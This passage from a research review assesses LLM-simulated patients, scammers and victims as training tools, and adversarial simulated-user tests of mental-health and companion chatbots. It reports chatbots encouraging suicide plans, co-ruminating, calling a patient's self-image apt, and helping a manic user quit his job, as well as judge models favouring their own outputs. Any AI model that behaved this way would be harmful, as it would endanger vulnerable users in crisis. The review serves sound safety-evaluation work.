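| Being clear | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Finding out what the patient wants | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Overall | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The SOPHIE group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group overall (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). This is the best evidence so far that practice with a language-model patient improves how people talk to a human being. The evidence is weaker than that difference suggests, because the SOPHIE group started lower and the two groups finished almost level. The researchers had assigned people at random, so the lower start was due to chance, and people who score low by chance tend to score higher the next time without any training. This may explain some of the SOPHIE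 group's greater improvement.

The trial also doesn't show which part of SOPHIE worked, because the reading group had neither practice nor feedback. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 but the avatar's realism only 3.4, and some found her "creepy", so a realistic avatar was apparently not essential. The second call took place on the same day as the training. Haut and colleagues didn't compare SOPHIE with practice on actors, a comparison a school would want before replacing actors.

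### From a simulated child to a real one

In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022) followed 22 Estonian police investigators from training into their actual interviews with children about suspected abuse. Guidelines recommend open questions, such as "Tell me what happened", because leading questions can make a child report things that never occurred. Interviewers generally know this but still ask leading questions.

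The training predates language-model patients. The investigator spoke to a computerized child aged four or six, and a human operator classified each question by type, such as open or leading. The software then randomly selected and played a video clip of a reply, using probabilities from research on how real children answer each type of question. A leading question was therefore more likely to bring out false details.

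Half of the investigators did four such interviews and got feedback after each one. They learned what had really happened to the child, discussed four of their questions and reworded the bad ones. The other half did four interviews without feedback, and most of them later did four more with it. The share of recommended questions rose with feedback and stayed roughly level without it. This suggests that, without feedback, investigators may not learn much even from simulated children who respond to the quality of the questions, as these did, at least in four short interviews.

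Seventeen investigators also supplied transcripts of real interviews with suspected victims and witnesses. In these, the share of recommended questions rose from 48% before the training with feedback to 59% after it. The average number of suggestive questions per interview fell from 6.2 to 1.8. Children gave fewer plain yes-or-no answers, and those who had not previously confirmed the abuse were no less likely to do so.

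This is the only study here in which simulated practice seems to have affected real people, but it is much less rigorous than the preceding training experiment. The researchers could not compare the two groups as planned because too few investigators took part and too few sent in later transcripts. Instead, they pooled 24 interviews from before the feedback training and compared them with about half as many from after it. The investigators chose which transcripts to hand over and knew what the training was about, so they might have picked their better interviews the second time. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make an expected improvement easier to confirm.

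The skill is also unusually easy to practice and measure. An investigator can learn to replace "Did he push you?" with "What happened then?" and do so with almost any child, whereas a therapist who learns to respond to one client's shame may have to respond quite differently to the next client's. Half of the simulated child witnesses cried, but none insulted the interviewer or tried to end the session, as a hostile client might.

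### What about difficult clients?

There is fair evidence that half an hour of practice with feedback, using simulated clients who are willing to talk, improves some communication skills when trainees are tested the same day with another simulated patient or an actor. Nobody has shown that the improvement lasts or carries over to work with real therapy clients. There is little evidence of even same-day improvement from practice with difficult clients. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned trainees to easier or harder simulated clients and then measured what they learned.

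*Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) provides the nearest comparison. Therapists met two versions of a simulated couple, one that quarreled and resisted attempts to calm them down, and a baseline. They rated the quarreling version's usefulness for training at 3.95 and the baseline's at 2.62. One said that the couple "started fighting, just as they do at home." The therapists were predicting that novices would benefit, but they had no results from novices to go on. They also found the quarreling version more realistic, so they may have rated it higher for its realism rather than its difficulty.

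The trials included difficult characters, but the researchers did not vary how difficult the characters were. The doctoral students met a client who joked about her suicidal thoughts, one who declared his love for the therapist and took offense at being refused, and one who politely insisted on quitting therapy. The results don't show whether the students handled these situations better by the end of the course. In Cecil and colleagues' trial, trainees rated their ability to deal with difficult client behavior 0.24 points higher on a 6-point scale after practicing with four AI patients, compared with a gain of 0.28 points among those who had watched videos.

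The only hint about behavior comes from Louie and colleagues' trial with 94 novices. All three simulated patients resisted advice, and both groups of novices made fewer inappropriate suggestions by the end. Learning not to push advice on a reluctant client would be valuable, since this is a common mistake. But nobody practiced with a patient who welcomed advice, so the trial can't show that the patients' resistance caused the improvement.

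The novices also reacted differently from one another to the patient's resistance. One thought it was a good way to ease into working with resistant patients, while another found the patient cold and felt "a tiny bit discouraged". Harder practice may therefore not be better for everyone. A beginner might do better to start with an easier patient and have a supervisor nearby for the first hard one.

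The participant with addiction experience doubted that this was the right kind of resistance to practice on. The simulated patient politely refused every suggestion, but the participant thought most real people would call the third or fourth one a really good idea just to make the counselor stop. A trainee who has only encountered open refusal could easily mistake that agreement for success.

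## Does practice against simulated manipulators and abusers help?

Counselors practice on simulated resistant clients to learn how to win their trust, but people who practice against a simulated scammer or controlling partner mostly need to learn to recognize manipulation and refuse it. Researchers have tested this second kind of practice mainly with scams. There is better evidence that an earlier system changes behavior, but it simulates ordinary quarrels, in which the other person is angry but willing to negotiate.

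### Quarreling with a theory behind it

In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a program that plays an opponent in a dispute, such as a dissatisfied customer. They based it on Interests-Rights-Power, a theory from negotiation research. People who appeal to interests talk about what each side needs, those who appeal to rights cite a rule or a standard of fairness, and those who use power threaten or attack. Threats tend to provoke more threats, so the theory advises people to keep the discussion on interests. The program uses a longer list of eight strategies, including making proposals, conceding a point and stating facts.

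After each message from the user, GPT-4 works through four steps:

1. It identifies the strategy the user has just used.
2. It predicts which strategy the opponent would use next.
3. It writes a reply that uses this strategy.
4. It scores the reply from 1 (most likely to make the quarrel worse) to 5 (least likely).

The conversation starts at 1, and earlier scores stay in the prompt so that the opponent's mood doesn't change abruptly. The program also suggests other messages the user could have sent and lets her see how the opponent would respond to each.

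Two of the developers compared replies from this design and simpler ones without knowing which design had produced each reply. Plain GPT-4 gave in too quickly, much as simulated patients do. A version with only the scores stayed angry whatever the user tried. With both the strategies and the scores, the opponent gave way after the user made several cooperative moves.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 40 people online. All watched a four-minute video about the theory and could consult a list of the strategies. Half also practiced with Rehearsal on up to three disputes. Each participant then argued by text with one of the researchers about a new dispute, and each side sent ten messages. The researcher didn't know which training the participant had received.

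| Average number of uses | Video and list only | With Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Proposals | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Power | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Rights | 0.5 | About 0 |

The people who had practiced behaved quite differently from those who had only studied the strategies, although they did not score significantly higher on a quiz about them. One person who had only studied the strategies said they were "a lot harder to implement and stick to" than to read about. The strongest evidence is for the increases in the use of interests and proposals. Shaikh and colleagues emphasize a 67% reduction in competitive messages, but the differences in the use of power (*p* = 0.028) and rights (*p* = 0.043) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing eight strategies.

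The human opponent also followed the same theory as the simulated one, opening aggressively, retaliating against threats and yielding to repeated cooperation. Participants had practiced with an opponent who rewarded cooperation and then faced another who did the same. A con artist would welcome a discussion of common interests, and a controlling partner may accept a concession and then seek another. Rehearsal is therefore good evidence that practice helps people calm a quarrel, at least on the same day, but it provides little evidence about whether practice helps them resist manipulation.

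### Being the target, helping the target or watching

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested practice against fraud with 144 people in China aged 50 or over. More than half were in their fifties. Everyone first read about warning signs of fraud, such as promises of high returns at low risk or free services offered as bait. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

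- **Targets** chatted with a scammer played by GPT-4o.
- **Helpers** tried to talk a potential victim, also played by GPT-4o, out of falling for a scam.
- **Observers** read a finished conversation between a scammer and a victim.
- **The control group** did nothing beyond the reading.

The first three groups did this once with an investment scam and once with a health scam. The simulated scammer could use only three warning signs in each conversation, and the simulated victim repeated a scammer's claims that contained three signs.

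After each round, participants read a new scam conversation and chose which of six warning signs it contained. Three were present. The score was

score = 2 × correct choices ÷ (choices made + signs present)

Someone who chose four signs, two of them correctly, would score 2 × 2 ÷ (4 + 3), or 0.57.

| Group | People | Average length of a conversation | Conversations with all three signs | Score compared with the control group |
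|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 33 | 3.1 minutes | 35% | Higher (*p* = 0.002) |
| Helpers | 40 | 5.5 minutes | 90% | Higher (*p* < 0.001) |
| Observers | 35 | Not measured | 100% | No significant difference (*p* = 0.16) |
| Control | 36 | None | None | – |

The test statistic for the three roles combined implies that a randomly chosen person who had taken a role would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. With no benefit, the figure would be 50%.

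The differences between roles are less certain. Helpers did significantly better than observers when the researchers compared only the three roles (*p* = 0.025), but not when they included the control group and corrected for the extra comparisons (*p* = 0.09). Helpers and targets did not differ significantly.

Helping the simulated victim could still plausibly work well because helpers had to explain what was wrong with the offer. Deng and colleagues told the victim not to accept vague advice such as "don't trust it". Observers saw every warning sign but apparently gained less than helpers, which suggests that seeing the signs isn't enough. The researchers also cite a field experiment by AARP, an American organization for older people, in which advising others against telephone fraud made people less susceptible to it themselves.

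In 42 of their 66 conversations, targets showed no interest or left before the scammer had used all three signs. That is the right way to treat a real scammer, but it meant that the most cautious people got the least practice. Some participants also found the simulation unconvincing. One said that real scammers use warm language and the program did not. Models' general weakness at playing manipulators may have contributed, though the researchers had also limited what the scammer could say.

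The size of the gain may be misleading because the control group spent less time on the subject than the other groups. The practice conversations also seem to have featured the same three signs as the test that followed, which would have given those groups a hint about the right answers.

About a month later, 84 of the participants took another test, and the groups no longer differed significantly. By the same calculation, someone who had taken a role now had a 60% chance of outscoring someone from the control group. The role-takers' scores had stayed about the same, while the control group's had risen slightly. The advantage may have shrunk, or the follow-up may have been too small to detect it, with only 17 to 31 people left in each group.

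A larger trial with students also found a benefit. In *ImmuniFraug*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 846 Chinese undergraduates to interact with a simulated scammer or to read official material about the same type of fraud. The scammer had a face and a voice, and tried to persuade students who hesitated. After at most five rounds, the program reviewed the student's decisions and explained how the scammer had built trust.

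Students who had faced the scammer did better on an eight-question test of fraud awareness (*p* = 0.026). The advantage was probably small, because in a simple comparison of two equal groups of this size, that *p*-value would correspond to about 0.15 standard deviations. The students may have learned more from the explanation at the end than from the conversation, just as counselors seem to learn more from feedback than from practice conversations.

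### Suspicion of honest people

Training against telephone scams should make people better at telling scammers from honest callers, so a test of it needs both. If the test included only scammers, someone who hangs up on every caller, including their bank's real fraud department, would get a perfect score.

Deng and colleagues did not measure wariness of honest contacts, because every conversation in their test was a scam. They left out honest ones deliberately, reasoning that they were teaching people to identify particular warning signs rather than to tell scams from non-scams. That is reasonable for a test of what people remember from a lesson, but it leaves open whether the lesson would make them safer without making them suspicious of everyone.

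Their scoring penalizes people only mildly for choosing signs that aren't there. A participant who ticked all six boxes would score 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 3), or 0.67, which is higher than the score of the person who chose four signs and got two right. Some people in the pilot study had chosen every sign, so the researchers changed the question format to discourage this. But without honest conversations for comparison, a rise in scores could partly reflect a greater readiness to see fraud everywhere.

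Some helpers' reactions show what this might look like. A few suspected that the simulated victim was a scammer. One of them refused to get involved, and another still believed this after the researchers had repeatedly explained the exercise. The helpers knew they were learning about fraud, so they might treat a real friend differently. But turning away someone who asks for help is a serious mistake, and a study of this kind should count how often it happens.

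### Prevention tools without learners

*Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also makes the user a helper. One model plays a scammer, another plays a kind, trusting target, and the user advises the target on how to respond. The developers chose an OpenAI model for the scammer because it was assertive, and a Gemini model for the target because it was more responsive to the user's advice. Cartoon icons remind users that they are playing a game.

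Hoffman and colleagues have reported only their own impression that the conversations work well, and still planned to test whether users learn to recognize scams. Deng and colleagues' results for helpers are encouraging for this design, but the two systems may not teach equally well. Users would have to explain less to a target who follows good advice at once than to the stubborn victim in the Chinese study.

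*StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates adults who groom children online for sexual abuse. The researchers want to build realistic simulations for supervised lessons that teach teenagers to recognize grooming. No children took part in the development. One bot played the adult and another played the teenager, and the researchers studied their conversations. They trained the system on chat logs of real offenders talking to decoys.

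The system separates planning the course of a conversation from writing each message, which made its conversations more coherent and less likely to stall than those produced by prompts alone. Four professionals with experience of online safety or grooming cases read excerpts and recognized important features of real cases, but found the simulated conversations faster and less adaptable than real ones.

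None of this shows that the system can protect anyone. The main measures score how much progress a simulated adult makes with a simulated teenager. A lesson would have to be judged by whether real teenagers recognize an approach sooner, end the conversation and tell someone. An and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system's educational effect. They have withheld the full model, prompts and data because offenders could reuse such a system. They say any classroom version would have adult supervision and a second model checking the replies.

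### Simulating the victim instead

Many professionals first hear about an offense from the victim. Practicing with a simulated victim can prepare them for that conversation, and it doesn't require the model to manipulate anyone.

In *VicSim*, Li, Liu and Huang (2025) built such a simulator to train dispatchers who receive incident reports by text message. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on reports to campus safety teams about matters such as theft, noise and suspicious activity. They also trained a second model to distinguish real messages from simulated ones, and trained the simulator to produce messages that the second model would classify as real.

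Online raters' scores for how human the messages seemed did not differ significantly between VicSim's messages and real ones, while GPT-4's seemed more artificial. But some raters said they didn't know how people write in an emergency, and VicSim's messages were longer and more grammatical than real ones. They averaged 15 to 17 words, compared with about 10 for real messages, and more than half contained no grammatical errors, compared with about 4% of the real ones.

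VicSim's victims were also too emotional. A real person reporting a disturbance wrote, "I keep hearing people slamming doors along the hallway." VicSim's version added that the person was "really scared" and asked for an officer. A dispatcher trained on such messages might learn to respond kindly when someone expresses fear, but get little practice with frightened people who don't say they are afraid. Li and colleagues did not test the simulator on dispatchers.

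Police officers use the Victim Interview Simulator, developed by the European project ISEDA, to practice a first interview with a woman who has experienced domestic abuse. ISEDA chose not to use a language model for it. *Design process of a serious game about domestic abuse* (Guardiola, Stasieńko and Espinosa Ospina, 2026) describes three scenarios with lifelike digital characters animated from recordings of actresses. The program tracks the woman's trust and impatience, which determine whether the officer can reach subjects such as sexual violence. According to CORDIS, the European Union's information service on EU-funded research, the scenarios draw on real cases, and the simulator is free and open-source.

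Guardiola and colleagues argue that designers need strict control over dialogue about such sensitive matters, and that AI-generated conversation can't guarantee what an officer will learn. Experts can check every line of prepared dialogue in advance. But the officer can only practice the conversations the designers anticipated, and would probably exhaust three scenarios fairly quickly. A possible compromise is to have a program decide when the model may reveal each fact, as PatientAct does, but the model could still phrase a safe fact in a harmful way.

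The evidence for ISEDA's simulator is also about how users received it. In a preliminary test, 19 practitioners tried one scenario and consistently saw the woman in it as vulnerable. *A Policy Brief for European Common Approaches to Fight Domestic Violence* (Mielismäki, Husso and colleagues, 2025) reports on pilots in Greece, Bulgaria and Catalonia. People attending seminars for police trainers rated the simulator 8.8 out of 10 for engagement and 8.7 for relevance to their work. They also learned from the seminars, but their gains in knowledge can't be attributed to the simulator alone. Nobody yet knows whether officers who use it conduct better interviews.

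### The missing study of simulated abusers

No published controlled study appears to have had a language model play a domestic abuser for police officers, social workers or other practitioners. Research on language models and domestic abuse has focused more on helping survivors. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), for example, evaluates chatbots' answers to people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor and harass them. There is some demand for simulated abusers, since Mielismäki and colleagues list perpetrators among the characters that ISEDA's training should add.

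Researchers would first have to check that the simulated abuser behaves like a real one. Specialists in domestic abuse could read the conversations without knowing what the researchers intended and note which forms of control appear. Without this check, the study might only be testing practice against plain aggression.

The next outcome to measure is how well trainees recognize abuse, and the test would need to include couples who quarrel without it. Suppose an officer watches 100 recorded interviews, 20 of which involve coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, isolating and intimidating a partner. The figures below are invented.

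| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive relationships recognized | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other relationships wrongly flagged | 8 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Share of flagged relationships that are abusive | 56% | 40% |

A study that showed the officer only the 20 abusive cases would report a large improvement. A study that used all 100 would also show that she had become much more likely to suspect people who are not abusive. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens after she flags a case, because a few more private questions may do little harm but an arrest could do a lot.

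The recordings should also include abusers who never raise their voices. The researchers could have one group practice with an aggressive persona and another with a subtle one, then test both groups on both kinds of abuser. This would show whether practicing against shouting makes people overlook quieter forms of control.

An officer may recognize that a man is controlling his wife and still let him take over the interview. The study should therefore have trainees interview an actor playing an abuser. Raters who don't know how each person trained should then judge the interviews. They could check whether the trainee accepted the abuser's claim that the couple were equally to blame, or repeated to him something his wife had said in confidence, which could put her in danger.

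To find out what the simulated abuser contributes, the researchers would need to compare it with another kind of practice, such as spending the same time with a simulated victim and receiving equally good feedback. If trainees improved equally with both, a police force might reasonably choose the simulated victim and avoid having a model abuse its trainees. Checking recordings of later interviews in real cases, as in the study of Estonian police investigators, would show whether either kind of practice affected the officers' work.

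For people living with an abusive partner, a study would have to measure whether practice helped them judge when to refuse, when to say nothing and whom to call, and whether they were safer months later. Greater assertiveness would be the wrong measure of success, because a partner might respond to a firmer refusal with violence. Researchers should work out with a domestic abuse service how to measure these outcomes before they let anyone practice alone.

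## What can simulated vulnerable users reveal about a chatbot?

Testing a chatbot with simulated users usually involves three language models. One plays a user in distress, another is the chatbot under test, and a third, the judge, scores the transcript.

### Where errors can enter

In *Inside MindEval*, Pombal describes a typical test, which the health company Sword Health developed with clinical psychologists. The patient model receives a detailed profile and a four-paragraph life story. The chatbot receives only a short clinical summary and acts as the therapist for 20 turns. The judge then rates the session from 1 to 6 on five criteria, including clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient. Twelve models each treated 50 simulated patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with an average of 3.83; a score of 3 to 4 means acceptable with notable limitations. Scores dropped when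 the developers extended the sessions to 40 turns.

The simulated patient is the most obvious source of error. Ten psychologists who played patients from the same kind of profile wrote short, guarded replies and refusals much more often than the patient model did. If a simulated patient accepts every suggestion, the test can't show how the chatbot responds when someone refuses one.

The chatbot in the test may also differ from the product people use. Researchers often connect directly to the underlying model, bypassing the app's instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier conversations. A dangerous reply in the test might never reach a user of the app, but an app's instructions could also make a safe model riskier.

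The judge's scores are hard to check because experts disagree. Four psychologists rated 60 MindEval sessions, and agreement between any two of them on which sessions were better ranged from 0.12 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with their average was about 0.38, so it is roughly as good as another psychologist, which isn't a very high standard here. Judges can also favor their own model's work. GPT-5, for example, ranked GPT-5's therapy higher than other judges did. Pombal recommends combining judges from different companies, which should reduce this favoritism. But the three judges that Sword Health tried agreed more with one another than with the psychologists, so combining them could reinforce a shared mistake.

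The ranking of the chatbots seems more reliable than their exact scores. When the developers replaced the patient model or the judge, more than 85% of the pairwise comparisons between chatbots had the same result.

### Thirty vulnerable users and nine chatbots

MindEval leaves out imminent self-harm and rewards good therapy. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, instead look for ways in which a supportive chatbot could make someone worse. Their test, SIM-VAIL, combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from the conversation:

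| Vulnerability | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| Depression | Confirmation of a belief |
| Psychosis | Permission for, or help with, a risky action |
| Mania | Reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) | An emotional dependence on the chatbot |
| Insecure attachment (fear of abandonment) | Agreement that the symptoms are trivial |
| | Admiration for suffering or an extreme state |

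Pairing each vulnerability with each aim gives 30 profiles. A user with mania who wants help with a risky action might say that he has slept three hours a night all week, has never thought so clearly, and needs help wording his resignation letter. A chatbot that praises his courage and improves the letter is doing what most users would want, but it is also helping him quit his job while manic.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. It was instructed to stay within the profile and choose messages likely to make the chatbot fail, without directly asking for methods of self-harm or violence. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Testing nine chatbots, with three attempts at each combination, produced 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior, and also rated 12 more specific risks.

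The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Users who wanted admiration for an extreme state, emotional dependence or help with a risky action got worse responses than those who wanted reassurance. Chatbots were mostly safe with users who had OCD, except when those users sought dependence or help with something risky. Concerning behavior also tended to increase as the conversation went on, especially with mania and psychosis.

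Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behavior, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok was an exception. Grok's conversations with OCD users were much like other chatbots', but those with manic users were far riskier. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

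Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' scores were lower. The judge was therefore probably not penalizing every conversation on these subjects.

To validate the test, 27 doctors rated individual exchanges, each a user message and the chatbot's reply. Their ratings of concerning behavior correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with one another's. They gave the user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. But none of the ten doctors who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors also rated exchanges one at a time, so their ratings can't show whether a real person would keep steering the conversation toward trouble for ten turns. A psychiatrist scored a third of the full conversations and agreed well with the judge, but he had helped design the test and write the profiles.

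Realism is also hard to define in simulated users. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another test of chatbots with simulated users, notes that clinicians may compare the simulated messages with therapy sessions, although people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. It also warns that simulated users may reproduce stereotypes, particularly of people who belong to several minorities.

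Since Claude models played the user and judged the results, Claude's low score could reflect favoritism. In a separate check, four models rated their own replies as less concerning than other judges did. The researchers therefore retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the original test, and they conclude that favoritism can't explain the result. The retest makes favoritism less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the two scores came from different judges.

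The researchers also replaced seriously concerning chatbot replies with safer ones and continued the conversations. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than without the change, a modest but useful effect for one edited message. In another experiment, they instead rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, which also made the chatbot's reply much safer. If one calmer message can prevent a failure, how well the scores reflect real conversations depends heavily on whether real users would send the messages that Claude wrote for them.

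### Four weeks of simulated therapy

Steenstra and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play 15 patients with alcohol use disorder over four weekly sessions. The patients represented five types of drinker from an American survey, each at three stages of readiness to change.

The patient model handles each message from the therapist in five steps. Suppose the therapist suggests giving up alcohol completely. The model first interprets this through the patient's beliefs, so a man who thinks he is beyond help takes it as an impossible demand. It then updates ten scores for his inner state, perhaps raising hopelessness from 4 to 5 out of 5. Next, it writes a reason for the change, such as the therapist ignoring his struggle. It chooses how he handles the feeling, perhaps by retreating into abstract argument, and finally writes his reply: "Easier said than done." Between sessions, a model writes a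 journal of the patient's week and decides whether he relapsed, quarreled with his family, quit therapy or killed himself.

The "six AI agents" in the study were really four chatbots and two controls. One control was a chatbot with instructions to shame its patients, and the other was a government booklet about drinking, which the simulated patients read in installments. The researchers planned 720 sessions, but only 369 took place because the other patients had already dropped out or died. The shaming chatbot lost all its patients after one session. The rest had these results, with 30 courses of treatment each:

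| Treatment | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological breakdowns | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without therapy instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini with instructions for motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT with the same instructions as Gemini | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

The transcripts are more informative than the totals. They show Character.AI's psychologist engaging in what Steenstra and colleagues call co-rumination, dwelling on a problem together without moving toward a solution. When one simulated patient compared depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, the chatbot discussed how to feel along the walls. Elsewhere, it agreed that the patient's mind was a "torture machine". When a patient described being thrown away like trash, it called this a good analogy and predicted that the patient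 would break again. That patient later died by suicide in the simulation. The chatbots also handled crises incompletely. Those instructed to look for danger asked about it more often, but they didn't try to calm the patient more often than plain ChatGPT did.

The finding that a government booklet is more harmful than a chatbot that discusses torture machines is hard to believe. A booklet can't respond to a patient in crisis, which might explain some of the bad outcomes. But the study had no untreated patients, so we don't know how many relapses and quarrels the model would have generated anyway. The totals also depend on how long patients stayed, because those who quit had no further weeks in which something could go wrong. The shaming chatbot was the worst therapist but had the fewest self-harm crises, probably because its patients left before expressing any.

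The same caution applies to the finding that therapy instructions made ChatGPT riskier. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist weakened its ordinary safeguards. But Gemini did much better with the same instructions, and fewer simulated users died by suicide with the instructed ChatGPT than with the plain version. The suicide counts are all too small, though, to show whether the treatments differed.

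Nine people with clinical training or experience gave the simulated patients 3.77 out of 5 for realism. One said a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", and another described two AIs stuck in a "metaphor argument". The conversation about the flooded mine may have lasted so long partly because both models kept extending the metaphor. Steenstra and colleagues reply that a dangerous response is a failure even if the patient isn't perfectly realistic. They're right, because no therapist should encourage anyone to think of themselves as trash. They also say that such failures are grounds for keeping a model from being released, but a regulator would also need to know how often they happen and what people would use instead.

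*SimAI* tested three chatbots in conversations with 42 simulated users, using text inserted in advance to make the conversations long. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. The chatbots' failures included encouraging harmful reasoning and misdescribing their own abilities. Psychologists had found similar failures when they played the users themselves, which is some evidence that the failures aren't just a product of two models talking to each other.

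### Companion chatbots in a suicidal crisis

Some of the people most at risk use companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested these apps and general chatbots through their public interfaces between May and July 2026. The results therefore include the effects of the apps' own instructions and filters, which SIM-VAIL bypassed.

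The six simulated users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Gemma 3, an openly available model, played them for 20 turns, and GPT-5.4 marked every harmful act by the chatbot, such as encouraging the plan, discouraging contact with other people or giving information about methods. There were 960 conversations, 120 for each chatbot or character.

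| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful acts |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok fully recognized the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still responded badly in most of them. When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5's share of seriously harmful conversations fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. The companion apps listened without judging but rarely referred anyone to crisis services. The character that called itself a therapist did worst, which is troubling because someone in a crisis might well choose it.

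A somewhat unrealistic user or biased judge probably couldn't account for such large differences between the groups. The smaller figures are less certain. The judge, GPT-5.4, found at least one harmful act in nearly half of the conversations with each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful acts, but no human checked whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. It may also have been stricter when the user's language was more explicit, which would exaggerate the increase in harm after a user revealed a plan.

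### What happened when real people took the test

The best comparison between simulated and real users comes from ordinary medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from one of three chatbots or to use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. Each person read an everyday scenario describing symptoms, then decided what kind of care to seek and named conditions that might explain them. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants.

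| | Real people with a chatbot | Simulated people with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right kind of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |

When given the full scenario directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. But in 16 of 30 conversations with real people that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, yet many users didn't include it in their answer. People who used a chatbot were no better at choosing care than those without one, and they were worse at naming conditions.

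Simulated users also varied much less. Each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot had ten simulated users. In 26 combinations, the ten either all chose the right kind of care or all chose the wrong kind.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether real people did better in the scenarios where simulated users did better. For choosing care, the regression coefficients were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated users scored 30 percentage points higher in one scenario than in another, real people would score about 10 points higher. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these estimates are imprecise, and the true coefficient for Command R+ could easily be zero.

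The coefficient could be low even if both groups struggled with the same scenarios. The simulated scores were nearly all 0% or 100%, so the gaps between scenarios were huge. If the gaps were smaller for real people, the coefficient would still have been low. This can't explain the results for naming conditions, where all three coefficients were zero or slightly negative. For that task, simulated users didn't help predict where real people would struggle.

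Customer service tests show similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people attempt tasks such as changing a flight, then compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers supplied too much information at once, and when the chatbot made a mistake, they quietly changed course instead of complaining as real people did. They also rated the service too highly. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and the four models trained specifically to act like people scored below the best general ones. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that played the customer could shift a chatbot's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers were least representative of people who spoke African American or Indian English.

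How much of this applies to psychiatric tests depends on what they measure. Bean and colleagues scored the user's final decision, so good advice that the user ignored counted as a failure. SIM-VAIL and the companion test avoid this problem by scoring the chatbot's replies. The simulated relapses and suicides that Steenstra and colleagues measure are much more vulnerable to it, because a model has to predict how a person would react to therapy, and simulated users in the medical study reacted quite differently from real ones.

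Scoring only the replies still leaves a problem, because the replies depend on what the user reveals. A simulated suicidal user may state a plan by the third message, while a real one may mention only that he is giving away his guitar. A chatbot could pass the test but miss the real user's risk. The simulated patients in the medical study made chatbots look better than they were with real people, but SIM-VAIL's users were trying to provoke failures and may make chatbots look worse. The gap found in the medical study therefore can't be used to correct psychiatric scores.

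The medical participants were also imagining an illness, and the simulation used one fairly simple prompt with chatbots from 2024. A better simulator might have predicted the participants' behavior more accurately. No published study appears to have made the same comparison with people in a psychiatric crisis, and it would be unethical to assign suicidal people to a chatbot to see whether it harms them.

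### Can it happen, and how often?

One transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal user. Estimating how often this happens is much harder, because it depends on who uses the chatbot as well as how it behaves:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of user of (share of conversations × failure rate with that kind of user)

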